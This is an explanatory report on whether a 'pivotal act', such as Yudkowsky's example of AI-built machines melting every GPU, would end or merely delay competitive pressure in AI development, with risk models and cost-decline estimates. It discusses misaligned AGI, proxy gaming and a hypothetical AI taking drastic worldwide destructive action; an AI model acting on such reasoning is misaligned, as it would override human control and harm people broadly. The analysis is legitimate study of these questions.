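# Does one decisive act end competitive pressure on AI safety, or only postpone it?

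## Why would a decisive act make it unnecessary to match unsafe rivals?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of the field deals with systems people use today, which make mistakes and which criminals can misuse. This report concerns its more speculative side, which deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people do. Some researchers fear that such an AI could be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers and users did not intend, and too capable for anyone to stop. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, by the safety team at the AI developer Anthropic, refers to outcomes of this kind when it mentions mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control.

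Misalignment is a worry because nobody writes a modern AI system's goals by hand. Developers train the system, adjusting it over a huge number of trials until it scores well on some measure that only stands in for what they want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case. Suppose an AI forecasts what a set of cameras will show, and its operators always choose the plan whose forecast contains the most happy people. They could easily end up with a world in which people merely look happy on camera.

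### What safety costs, and why the cost matters in a race

Guarding against such failures takes work that a careless developer can skip. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed extra code, extra testing and not being able to do everything the fastest way. He proposed, as a claim for readers to vote on, that a careful project will normally need at least 50% more time than a careless one, or two more years, whichever is less. The comparison assumes that both projects have the same ideas and similar computing resources, and that the careful one hurries where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%. If the careless team needs two years, the careful team needs at least three, so it must start at least a year earlier to finish at the same time. This is a conjecture,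 since nobody has timed such a pair of projects.

Making an AI safer can also make it less capable. Hubinger and his co-authors propose using a language model (an AI that predicts text) only to predict what people would write, never what another AI would write, because a prediction of a malign AI could itself be dangerous. They concede that such a model can do no more than some group of highly capable people could manage under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, say five years. An unrestricted model might eventually do much more.

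A developer with no rivals could more easily accept a safe AI that performs worse. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, remarked in 2017 that avoiding an unsafe AI is easy, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that what matters is how much one gives up by doing so. He asked for methods that produce an AI as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build, or at least methods whose overhead, as a share of the total, shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful. This requirement is called competitiveness, and the overhead is called the alignment tax.

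Christiano's main practical reason for wanting safe methods to be competitive is that a developer who adopts an uncompetitive one alone cannot expect the danger to go away, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require everyone to use safe methods, but a country that held its own industry back would risk losing its place to a less prudent one, and the less competitive the methods are, the harder it becomes to get everybody to accept them. He also argued that researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but if it is not, they have great trouble telling how far behind it will leave its users, so they can only guess whether it is just "a bit uncompetitive".

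Competitiveness covers more than one thing, and the differences turn out to matter for the idea of a decisive act. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split it in two:

- Training competitiveness concerns the making of the system. A method has it if a team with a reasonable lead could afford to use the method without throwing that lead away.
- Performance competitiveness concerns the finished product. A method has it if the resulting AI would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI, for example by filling the same economic niches.

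A proposal can do well on training competitiveness and badly on performance competitiveness. In what Hubinger calls microscope AI, developers train a model on data, inspect its insides to learn what it has learned, and leave all decisions to people. Training a powerful predictive model looks affordable, but the model doesn't act on its own, so a firm that wants cheap automated labour will buy something else. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes cost, performance and date competitiveness. A system is date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later. Cost and date together roughly make up Hubinger's training competitiveness.

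Hubinger also warns against caring only about safety. Doing nothing is safe in the sense that it causes no catastrophe, but it leaves the world as exposed to one as before. He lists three ways a safe system might reduce the overall danger: by giving others a model to copy, by helping with further alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they can use it to reduce the risk by other means. Others will copy a safe AI only if it is attractive to them, but it doesn't have to attract them to give its owners a decisive advantage.

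### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. MIRI (2024) recounts that at the time it had lost confidence in its earlier research programme and was looking for more promising plans. Four of the early points on the list concern rivals. The argument below combines them with one step from a written conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky.

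1. The leader has a short head start. After AGI becomes possible there will be, in the best case, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it. During that period those few can still choose not to scale it up to a lethal level.
2. Weaker actors soon gain the same power. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, Yudkowsky claims, five other actors will be able to. The necessary chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the methods and publishing them, so that an actor with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power can do what only the leader could do before.
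3. A merely harmless AI does not stop them. A sponge is harmless too, he observes, and building one does nothing to prevent a less careful laboratory from catching up and destroying the world six months later. His example of such a laboratory was Facebook AI Research.
4. The leader must therefore use its AI for some single, very large thing that does stop them.
5. No weak AI can do that thing. If people could stop every dangerous project with their present abilities, they could do it now, and nobody has found a way. An AI that is safe only because it is feeble will be too feeble for this as well.

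The figures in this list are Yudkowsky's estimates, and he gives no calculation for the five actors or the six months. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap at one, two or three years. His reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers, but it requires the gap to be short compared with the time it takes to make a competitive AI safe. If the gap were thirty years, the leader could continue its alignment research.

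The literature calls such a decisive act a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, reserves the term for good events that decisively settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one. An invention or piece of research that is merely useful would not qualify. The entry's candidates include a limited AI that prevents the rise of all hostile superintelligences.

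Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. In the 2021 conversation, he describes an AGI designing tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. He says he does not advocate this. The machines would have to find their targets in a complicated environment full of things they must not damage, which makes the task needlessly hard to align, and he thinks some other act would be safer. He will not name the act he prefers because, he says, every act strong enough is far outside what people consider politically acceptable. He uses the GPU example to show, with some exaggeration, how powerful an act would need to be to stop everyone else and how shocking it would sound. If a listener is outraged, he can answer that he does not plan to do it.

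Ngo challenged Yudkowsky's fifth step. He suggested that the leader could instead use AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. If an AI that only answers questions could do this, the leader would not need to do anything as violent as melting chips. Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considers this more dangerous than engineering small machines, so he thinks anyone able to do it safely would do better to perform some other act first. Ngo said this was a crux for him, though neither had an experiment that could settle it. He thinks an AI could understand the world far better than people do without acquiring goals about it, while Yudkowsky expects such understanding to bring goals, just as the ability to drive red cars brings the ability to drive blue ones.

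### Why a slow, costly AI might be good enough

A leader that needs only one decisive act can build a much more limited AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out human orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort, whereas a "sovereign" AI would pursue long-term goals on its own judgement. A limited AI can ask its operators when an instruction is unclear. Its designers can also restrict its abilities to what the task requires, and describing one task to it safely is easier than describing everything people value.

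Building a limited AI would be easier, but still difficult. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that more resources and more ability help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire them in every part of the system. A general AI also doesn't have separate modules for cars and aircraft that its makers could set to different strengths.

A critic in the discussion attached to the Arbital entry argued that an AI that waits for people to make every medium- and long-term decision is "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". Human attention would soon run short, he said, and an AI that simply predicted its operators' wishes would outpace one that waited. His opponent doubted that the limited AI would be at a computational disadvantage and thought it avoided many of the more dangerous problems. Even if the critic is right, the disadvantage matters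 only while rivals can exploit it. The inference being tested is that if an act stops the rivals, a safe AI that is slow, expensive and narrow is good enough.

A decisive act nearly removes the need for performance competitiveness, because the AI has to be good at only one task and doesn't have to fill any economic niche. Training competitiveness matters only until the act takes place, but until then the team must stay ahead, because a team that reaches the dangerous level after its rivals is too late to prevent the danger. MIRI (2017), in a statement of its strategy, therefore requires a project with a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety, and *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* puts the required lead at a year or more over less cautious competitors.

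Hubinger describes a milder version of the same trade. Developers could train an AI only on science, engineering and mathematics, and keep it from modelling humans. It would be useless for many purposes, but its inventions might give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, which they could then use to align more competitive kinds of AI. He also warns that the same inventions could make advanced AI much easier for others to build without making it any more likely to be aligned.

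### The premise that rivals do not come back

If a slow, safe AI can be used to stop unsafe rivals in a given year, it is good enough for that year. Concluding that it will remain good enough requires assuming that the rivals won't come back. If they return after ten years, the AI's owner will still be at a disadvantage unless it has used that time to remove it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "fully competitive safety", the ability to keep up with extremely incautious actors, from "permanent safety", the avoidance of loss of control for ever after. His definition of solving the problem requires neither. Believers in a decisive act drop the requirement to keep up, and their justification depends on how long the rivals will be gone.

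In the sequence of steps MIRI's statement describes, a limited AI ends what MIRI calls the acute risk period, the time during which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. A "stable period" must follow, in which people improve their judgement and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous systems before anyone makes irreversible decisions about the long-term future. MIRI does not say how long this period has to last or what would keep it stable. Yudkowsky's essay leaves the same questions open, because each time he asks whether an act would be enough, the disaster it has to prevent is six months to three years away.

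He also gives a reason to doubt that the rivals would stay away voluntarily. Even if every powerful actor refrained from building AGI, he writes, this would only delay the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He is arguing against relying on voluntary restraint, but his reasoning also applies if somebody has destroyed the strong actors' machines, because weaker and weaker actors would still gain the dangerous capability.

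Whether the act in the GPU example ends competition or only postpones it depends on whether the tiny machines keep working. If they melt every GPU on Earth and then fall apart, the chip designs, factories and engineers survive, and rivals are delayed only as long as it takes to make new chips. If the machines stay in the air and melt each new GPU as it leaves the factory, no rival can return by the same route, but somebody has to control the machines and keep them working for as long as anyone might want to build the chips again.

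## What would count as ending the pressure rather than postponing it?

Suppose a developer uses a limited AI to stop every dangerous AI project in the world. Someone who calls this a success could mean any of three things. The act might permanently prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI against the developer's wishes, delay rivals for a set number of years, or improve the odds of a good outcome even if rivals remain or return. Only the first removes competitive pressure by itself. With the other two, something else has to end the pressure before rivals build a dangerous AI.

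### Arbital's deck of cards

Arbital requires a pivotal act to make "a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls this a guarded term, meaning that readers should resist stretching it, because people whose project turns out to matter less than they thought will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant by some roundabout route. For example, someone who writes a paper about robotic cars and unemployed truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are likelier to race for AI. Even if each step is true, the paper won't change much about how the race ends.

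The entry then compares AI development to dealing cards. Most of the deck is ordinary systems such as voice assistants and chess programs. A few cards are aces, with red aces standing for good superintelligences and black aces for disastrous ones. The dealer keeps going until an ace turns up or some other card stops the deal. The next card may be an ace no matter how many voice assistants have come out before it.

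In Arbital's card analogy, permanent exclusion corresponds to a Joker that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace. Arbital counts this card as hugely significant but not necessarily good. The entry doesn't explain the caveat, but one reason is that the Joker also blocks the red aces, which stand for good superintelligences. An owner who wants to shut out rivals and still build a good superintelligence later needs a card that removes only the black aces.

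A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% also counts as pivotal, even though the dealing continues and a black ace may still come up. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but the change is too small to be pivotal.

In Arbital's card analogy, a card that makes the dealer 1% slower does not count. The analogy has no card that stops the deal for thirty years, which is what a large but temporary decisive act would do. Such a card would leave the deck unchanged, so when the deal resumed, the next ace would be as likely to be black as before. People would value the extra thirty years of life, but on a scale of a billion years the pause matters only if somebody uses it to change the mix of aces. By Arbital's standard, a fixed delay is valuable only as a means to better odds or a permanent stop.

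One of the possible pivotal acts on Arbital's list is a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. The entry doesn't explain why temporary is better, but presumably a permanent block would need an AI that always had the power to enforce it. A temporary block, however, can make a difference a billion years later only if people do something lasting while it holds.

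Another example on the list does nothing to stop the rivals. A limited AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and its operators use it to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Arbital accepts that this would not save the world by itself, since the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. It counts as pivotal because they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work while everyone else rushed. At that speed, a six-month lead over a rival gives them 5,000 years, so the competition continues but they hardly feel the pressure.

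Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies among its borderline cases, again without explanation. Such a government fits any of the three readings, depending on how long it lasts, which nobody could know when it took power. If it never fails, it excludes rivals for good. If it collapses after a century, it only delayed them, and whether the odds improved depends on what people did in that time.

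### The dispute over short delays

LessWrong users have argued at length over whether an act that buys only a little time counts as a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter defended some of these uses, arguing that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way of turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome. For example, if a second plan will succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, the act only needs to secure those six years. Without such a plan, the act must allow people to hold everyone back for as long as they need. The commenter preferred the open-ended kind of act, because predictions that people will do something very novel within a given number of years often turn out wrong.

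Another commenter's standard example was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time. This person expected alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not easy enough for OpenAI to solve it within its lead over the field, which the commenter estimated at about six months at the time. Raemon answered that the people who stretched the term had no such second step in mind and seemed surprised to learn that they needed one.

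One participant in the discussion objected to the term because they thought it drew an artificial line between possible actions and pushed people towards heroic ones, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mainly by adding many layers of defence. Raemon was not sure that this objection was wrong, but thought that people who reject the idea should stop using the term rather than water it down.

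In a later exchange on the same forum, one commenter said that an act is not pivotal unless it gains ample time, and another replied with Arbital's example of the fifty fast researchers. The second commenter was right about the wording, since Arbital's definition sets no minimum number of years. An act can therefore be pivotal and still leave the people in charge under pressure, either from rivals or from their own reasons to hurry.

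### A model of yearly risk

The disputants agreed on more than they seemed to. Everyone who accepted the term thought that a delay must last longer than the work it is for. Its length depends on enforcement, meaning the monitoring, inspection and force that keep others below the danger threshold. Above that level of capability, a misaligned AI could cause global catastrophe. Let p be the yearly failure risk, the chance that enforcement, having held until now, fails during the coming year and somebody crosses the threshold. The figures in this model are invented for illustration.

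If enforcement has the same chance p of failing each year, the chance that it lasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, enforcement has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100, and on average it fails after 50 years. A smaller p makes it last longer on average, but its chance of lasting forever is zero for any constant p above zero.

Now suppose that the risk starts higher, at 5%, but falls by a fifth each year, to 4%, then 3.2%, and so on. The chance of never failing is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.968 × …, which levels off at about 78%. From the twelfth year onwards, the world that began with the higher risk is more likely to have avoided failure.

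The difference is whether the sum of the yearly risks is finite. For a yearly risk p, 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, so the chance of surviving a run of years is at most e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of their risks. If s grows without limit, the chance of surviving falls towards zero. If s stays finite and no single year brings certain failure, some chance of never failing remains, and when s is below 1 that chance is at least 1 − s. The falling risks in the example add up to 25%, so the chance of never failing is between 75% and 78%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the same condition for civilisation, which has a positive chance of surviving in the long run only if cumulative risk is finite.

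*Survival Strategies* (2008) converts an endless series of shrinking risks with a finite sum into the number of years at the starting risk that would be equally dangerous. If the risk starts at 5% a year and shrinks by a fifth each year, keeping rivals out for all time would be about as risky as keeping them out for five years at a constant 5%.

A falling risk is not always enough. Suppose the risk of failure each year is 5% divided by the number of the year, so it is 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and 0.5% in the tenth. The yearly risk shrinks towards zero, but the sum of these risks grows without limit, so failure is certain in the end.

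| Yearly failure risk | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 82% | 55% | 13% | 0% |
| 5%, falling by a fifth each year | 80% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year | 86% | 82% | 77% | 0% |

By the strict test, the pressure ends only in the middle row and is merely postponed in the other two. But the bottom row fails that test even though, after 100 years, the chance that enforcement has held would be almost the same as in the middle row, and after 10,000 years it would still be about 61%. Someone planning a decisive act needs the total risk to stay low over the period that matters to them, not forever.

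The length of that period depends on whether there is an exit, meaning a change that makes enforcement unnecessary, such as a way of aligning AI so cheap that nobody gains by skipping it. If reaching an exit takes six years, a constant 2% yearly risk of enforcement failing leaves an 89% chance of getting there. If it takes thirty, the chance is 55%. If the time needed is unpredictable, and each year in which enforcement holds brings a 5% chance of an exit, the exit comes before the failure about 71% of the time. With a 2% yearly chance of an exit, this drops to about 49%. After an exit, the yearly failure risk no longer matters, so a constant risk that would make failure almost certain over a thousand years may be tolerable until then.

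Two of the model's assumptions are somewhat doubtful. It assumes that somebody knows p. A person might instead think enforcement is equally likely to be perfectly sound or to fail at 4% a year. That person expects a 2% risk in the first year, the same as someone certain of a 2% annual risk, but should give enforcement about a 51% chance of lasting a century rather than 13%, because the sound version would last. This uncertainty strengthens the case for a decisive act. The model also treats every failure as final, whereas an owner who caught a returning rival in time might stop it again.

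The third feature favours the other side. The model counts only actual failures, but an owner that expects enforcement to fail in twenty years has reason to hurry well before then, so that its own AI is ready for the returning rival. The act was supposed to remove that pressure.

### Lasting security, and two kinds of risk

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same calculation for all threats to humanity's long-term future in *The Precipice*, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length. Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord considers short because it is 5% of the time our species has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would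 be just over 90%. Ord proposes treating the total risk over time as a budget that every generation draws on and nobody can refill.

Ord argues that people must first get out of immediate danger, and must also build lasting safeguards that make failure almost impossible. A decisive act in AI could achieve the first at once. The second may take less effort than it sounds, because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks keep reducing risk in later centuries. Ord therefore thinks the danger could keep falling without people working harder each century. Whether this holds for keeping rivals away from AI depends on whether that job gets harder over time.

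The post corrects Ord's account on one point. A risk that never falls can also be acceptable if it is small enough and the future has an end. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year, for example, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Government enforcement is unlikely to get the risk nearly that low, but the same reasoning makes a constant 2% bearable for six years.

The distinction between state risk and step risk, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also matters here. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain situation, so it builds up with time. Bostrom's example is a soldier who is more likely to be shot the longer he keeps his head above a parapet. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice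 as fast does not halve the danger. Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

Building the first superintelligence is perhaps the clearest step risk, according to the EA Forum entry. The decisive act is also a step risk, since the limited AI that carries it out could go wrong. If rivals could return at any time afterwards, the world faces a state risk, measured by the yearly chance of failure. The act can therefore replace one large step risk with a smaller one followed by a state risk. This is an improvement if the state risk is low and people use the time to make the postponed step safer. Bostrom's argument for delay has this form. He judged, when he wrote, that a decade of waiting would do very little harm, while the extra preparation might be very valuable. He added that the number of years might not matter in itself, only how much progress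 people have made on controlling a superintelligence by the time it arrives.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines both kinds of risk in one formula for the danger from a country's own AI. One part of the danger depends on how capable existing AI is, and the other on how fast developers are making it more capable. Safety knowledge shrinks both. When developers pause, the second part disappears at once, while the first continues but falls as researchers learn more. In Gan's illustrative calibration, one year of safety research cuts the danger to about 36% of its starting level. If researchers kept learning at that rate, the total danger over an endless pause would be no more than that of about twelve months at the starting level. Because this total is finite, the pause would be safe to continue by the finite-sum test.

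This part of the calculation leaves out the rival who secretly carries on. Gan analyses that danger for a treaty in which two countries stop improving their AI while the quantity of chips keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader if it cheated. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to notice cheating and respond, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, which rests on assumed costs and benefits, the monitoring stops being worthwhile for both countries after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that date to month 31.8.

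## How soon could rivals return if nothing more were done?

In Gan's example, two countries agree to stop, and they watch each other. Someone who carries out a decisive act stops everyone else by force, but might not inspect them or forbid anything afterwards. The rivals would keep their money, their engineers and whatever the act did not destroy.

If the act erased trained models but spared the chips, a rival that could already reach the danger threshold could retrain its model within months. If the act destroyed the chips too, everyone has to wait for new ones. In both cases the richest rivals can return first. Poorer ones follow as better methods and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching the threshold. Some newcomers can avoid much of that cost by downloading a finished model or hiring people who have built one.

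### Why the threshold gets cheaper to reach

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the fall in price with a simple formula. A developer spends a sum of money i on compute, the processing power that trains an AI. The state of chip technology fixes how many operations that money buys, f_h(i), and the state of AI methods fixes how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)). Manufacturers improve chips and researchers improve methods, so both functions rise over time, with two results:

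- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it.
- The performance effect: a given sum of money buys better performance each year, so those who spend most keep reaching new capabilities first.

Their illustration compares a company that spends heavily to build the best AI, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with a certain new capability. As chips and methods improve, the big spender becomes able to build one, then the second company, and finally the individual, without any of them spending more. By then the big spender has a much better model.

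Training prices have fallen in this way. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. On average, the first price fell nearly 4x a year and the second a little over 3x.

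In ordinary competition the performance effect protects the leader, but it does much less for the owner of a limited AI after a decisive act. The danger threshold is a fixed level of capability, so the access effect alone determines when a rival can cross it. By then the owner might have a far more capable AI, but that helps only if a stronger AI can protect the world from a weaker one. The owner also has to keep training better systems to benefit from the performance effect, and the act was supposed to make that unnecessary.

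Pilz and colleagues write that when a leader's models reach a ceiling and stop becoming more useful, the access effect continues and smaller actors close the gap. An owner that chooses not to improve its limited AI puts itself in the same position. Pilz and colleagues also point out that if leading developers refuse to deploy a model they recognise as uncontrollable, the ability to build such a model still spreads, and they expect more and more actors to acquire it during a long pause.

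### How fast methods improve

Better methods probably account for most of the fall in price, but nobody knows their rate of improvement well. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability shrinks in a year. The best-known estimate is about 3x, from Ho and colleagues (2024). It uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text.

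*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gathers the published estimates. Their central values run from 3x to about 20x a year, and their error bars from 1.1x to 300x. The writer's own best guess is 10x once post-training is included (the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models outgrow each benchmark before it can show a long trend. The writer, who co-wrote the paper behind one of the estimates, concedes that a critic's objection could make the true growth as much as nine times slower than that paper found.

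In December 2025 Aaron Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 into bands by their average score on ten benchmarks, then measured how fast the lowest training compute used to reach each band fell. The median across the bands was 16x a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each band came to 57x, which he rounded to 60x. He forecast a lower rate of 20x for the following year, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

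Much of the difference from 3x arises because Scher was measuring catch-up, the speed at which others can use little compute to repeat what somebody has already done. Followers know that the thing is possible, and may know roughly how the leader did it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The usual way of counting a follower's compute leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Scher's figure also includes gains from post-training, which the 3x figure leaves out.

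Scher's method is also sensitive to single models. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in one band, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined it about a week later with far less compute, according to the estimates. A week is too short for methods to have improved tenfold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the method must be unreliable because its results ranged from about 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year, depending on the band and the data. He suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, had driven the headline result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell only to 44x, so Shah withdrew that point. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but he agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. Shah forecast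 that matching a particular DeepSeek model after a year would take about 13x less compute, and Scher forecast 20x less.

How soon rivals could return after a decisive act depends mainly on whether they have anything to copy. If only the leader's AI has crossed the danger threshold, and the leader lets no outsider use it, rivals can't train on its answers. They could still distil any weaker models that survive, but distillation is an efficient way to reach a level that another model has already reached, and the surviving models would all be below the threshold. A rate nearer the older estimates is then more plausible than 60x. Epoch AI's essay gives one comparison in which catch-up methods contribute little to the calculation. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a broad exam, although both used the same training compute, which implies an improvement of 2x to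 5x a year. If the leader's AI leaks, or the leader sells access to it, the catch-up rates become relevant again.

### What happens to a billion-dollar run

Pilz and colleagues report that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4x a year. Chips that use less precise numbers, which AI training can tolerate, increased it by up to another tenfold. The data end in 2021, so the 1.4x average may not match today's rate.

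Suppose a training run that just reaches the danger threshold costs $1 billion (an invented figure) on the day of the act. Assume also that the act spared the chips and the factories, that methods go on improving 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, and that the two gains multiply. The price then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 every year. After five years it has fallen by a factor of 4.2⁵, or about 1,300, to about $0.8 million.

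If all research on AI methods stopped but chips kept improving, the price would fall over five years by a factor of only 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, and the run would still cost about $190 million. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly improvement in methods (chips improve 1.4x) | Cost after two years | Cost after five years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $510 million | $190 million | 20.5 years |
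| 2x | $130 million | $5.8 million | 6.7 years |
| 3x | $57 million | $0.8 million | 4.8 years |
| 10x | $5 million | $1,900 | 2.6 years |
| 20x | $1.3 million | $60 | 2.1 years |

The $1,900 and $60 figures are not forecasts. Epoch AI's essay raises a similar doubt about the 10x figure. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released nearly six years apart, so at 10x a year the later one should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not very different. The essay's explanation is that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements in method help more as models get larger.

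The 3x row has more support from actual prices. The costs of the image classifier and GPT-3 fell 3x to 4x a year, including the effect of cheaper chips, which is close to the 4.2x in the example. Both were modest systems by current standards, and the cost of a training run at the danger threshold may fall at a different rate.

At that rate, the billion-dollar run would cost $57 million two years later, so Yudkowsky's guess that five more actors could destroy the world two years after the first does not seem far-fetched. But Pilz and colleagues stress that training a very large model is difficult engineering, and that a group with enough compute but without skilled researchers might still fail.

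Stopping research but leaving chips alone, as in the first row of the table, would greatly slow the fall in price. Even so, the run would cost $190 million after five years, which many governments and large companies could afford. If chips stopped improving while research continued at 3x, the run would cost about $4 million.

### Finished models and new entrants

A rival can save most of the cost of training by starting from a model that somebody else has released. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Epoch AI measured how far these models trail the best closed ones, which their makers keep on their own servers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag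 was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the older closed model. A similar analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 gave an average of three months.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their makers focus on the public tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private results are also imperfect, because testers who run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version.

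Governments have tested hacking ability separately. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated attacks it got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US equivalent, also found GLM-5.2 about equal in hacking to a closed model from February 2026. A later estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model six to seven months behind, so it is not clear that the gap is still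 shrinking.

AISI warns against extending its result to other abilities, or assuming that open models will soon match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026. The danger threshold presumably lies beyond such a jump. All these figures also measure how far open developers trail leaders who are still working. If an act shut down only the few companies with the best closed models, open developers would start four to seven months behind them on these measures. They might need longer than that to catch up, because they would no longer have the leaders' newest models to imitate.

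Released weights also make it harder to strike everyone at once. People keep copies on private machines that nobody monitors, and as AISI points out, a developer cannot withdraw them or restore the safeguards that users remove. An act against large data centres would leave these copies intact. Some can run without a data centre, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best AI within a year. Someone who has saved a copy can spend their compute on improving it instead of training a model of that level again.

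The list of developers has grown as well. The models in Epoch AI's comparison come from companies and institutes in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored higher with about a sixth of the compute. That is nearly a threefold reduction per year, without counting the better score. By January 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, had a model that scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, apparently with less than a tenth of the compute. The size of that last reduction is uncertain because the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

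Companies now try harder to keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 paper on GPT-4, which gave almost no information about how the company built the model. When methods are secret, they spread mainly through leaks, people changing employers, and independent discovery by other teams. A decisive act would not stop this spread. It might also bring new actors into the race, because it would show every government what a sufficiently capable AI can do for its owner.

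### What would hold them back

Destroying the chips would delay everyone much longer than erasing models would, but the length of the delay depends on whether the chip factories survive. If they do, a rival could return before they replace the world's stock, because it needs only enough chips for one training run at the threshold. A rich buyer or a determined government could claim the first deliveries.

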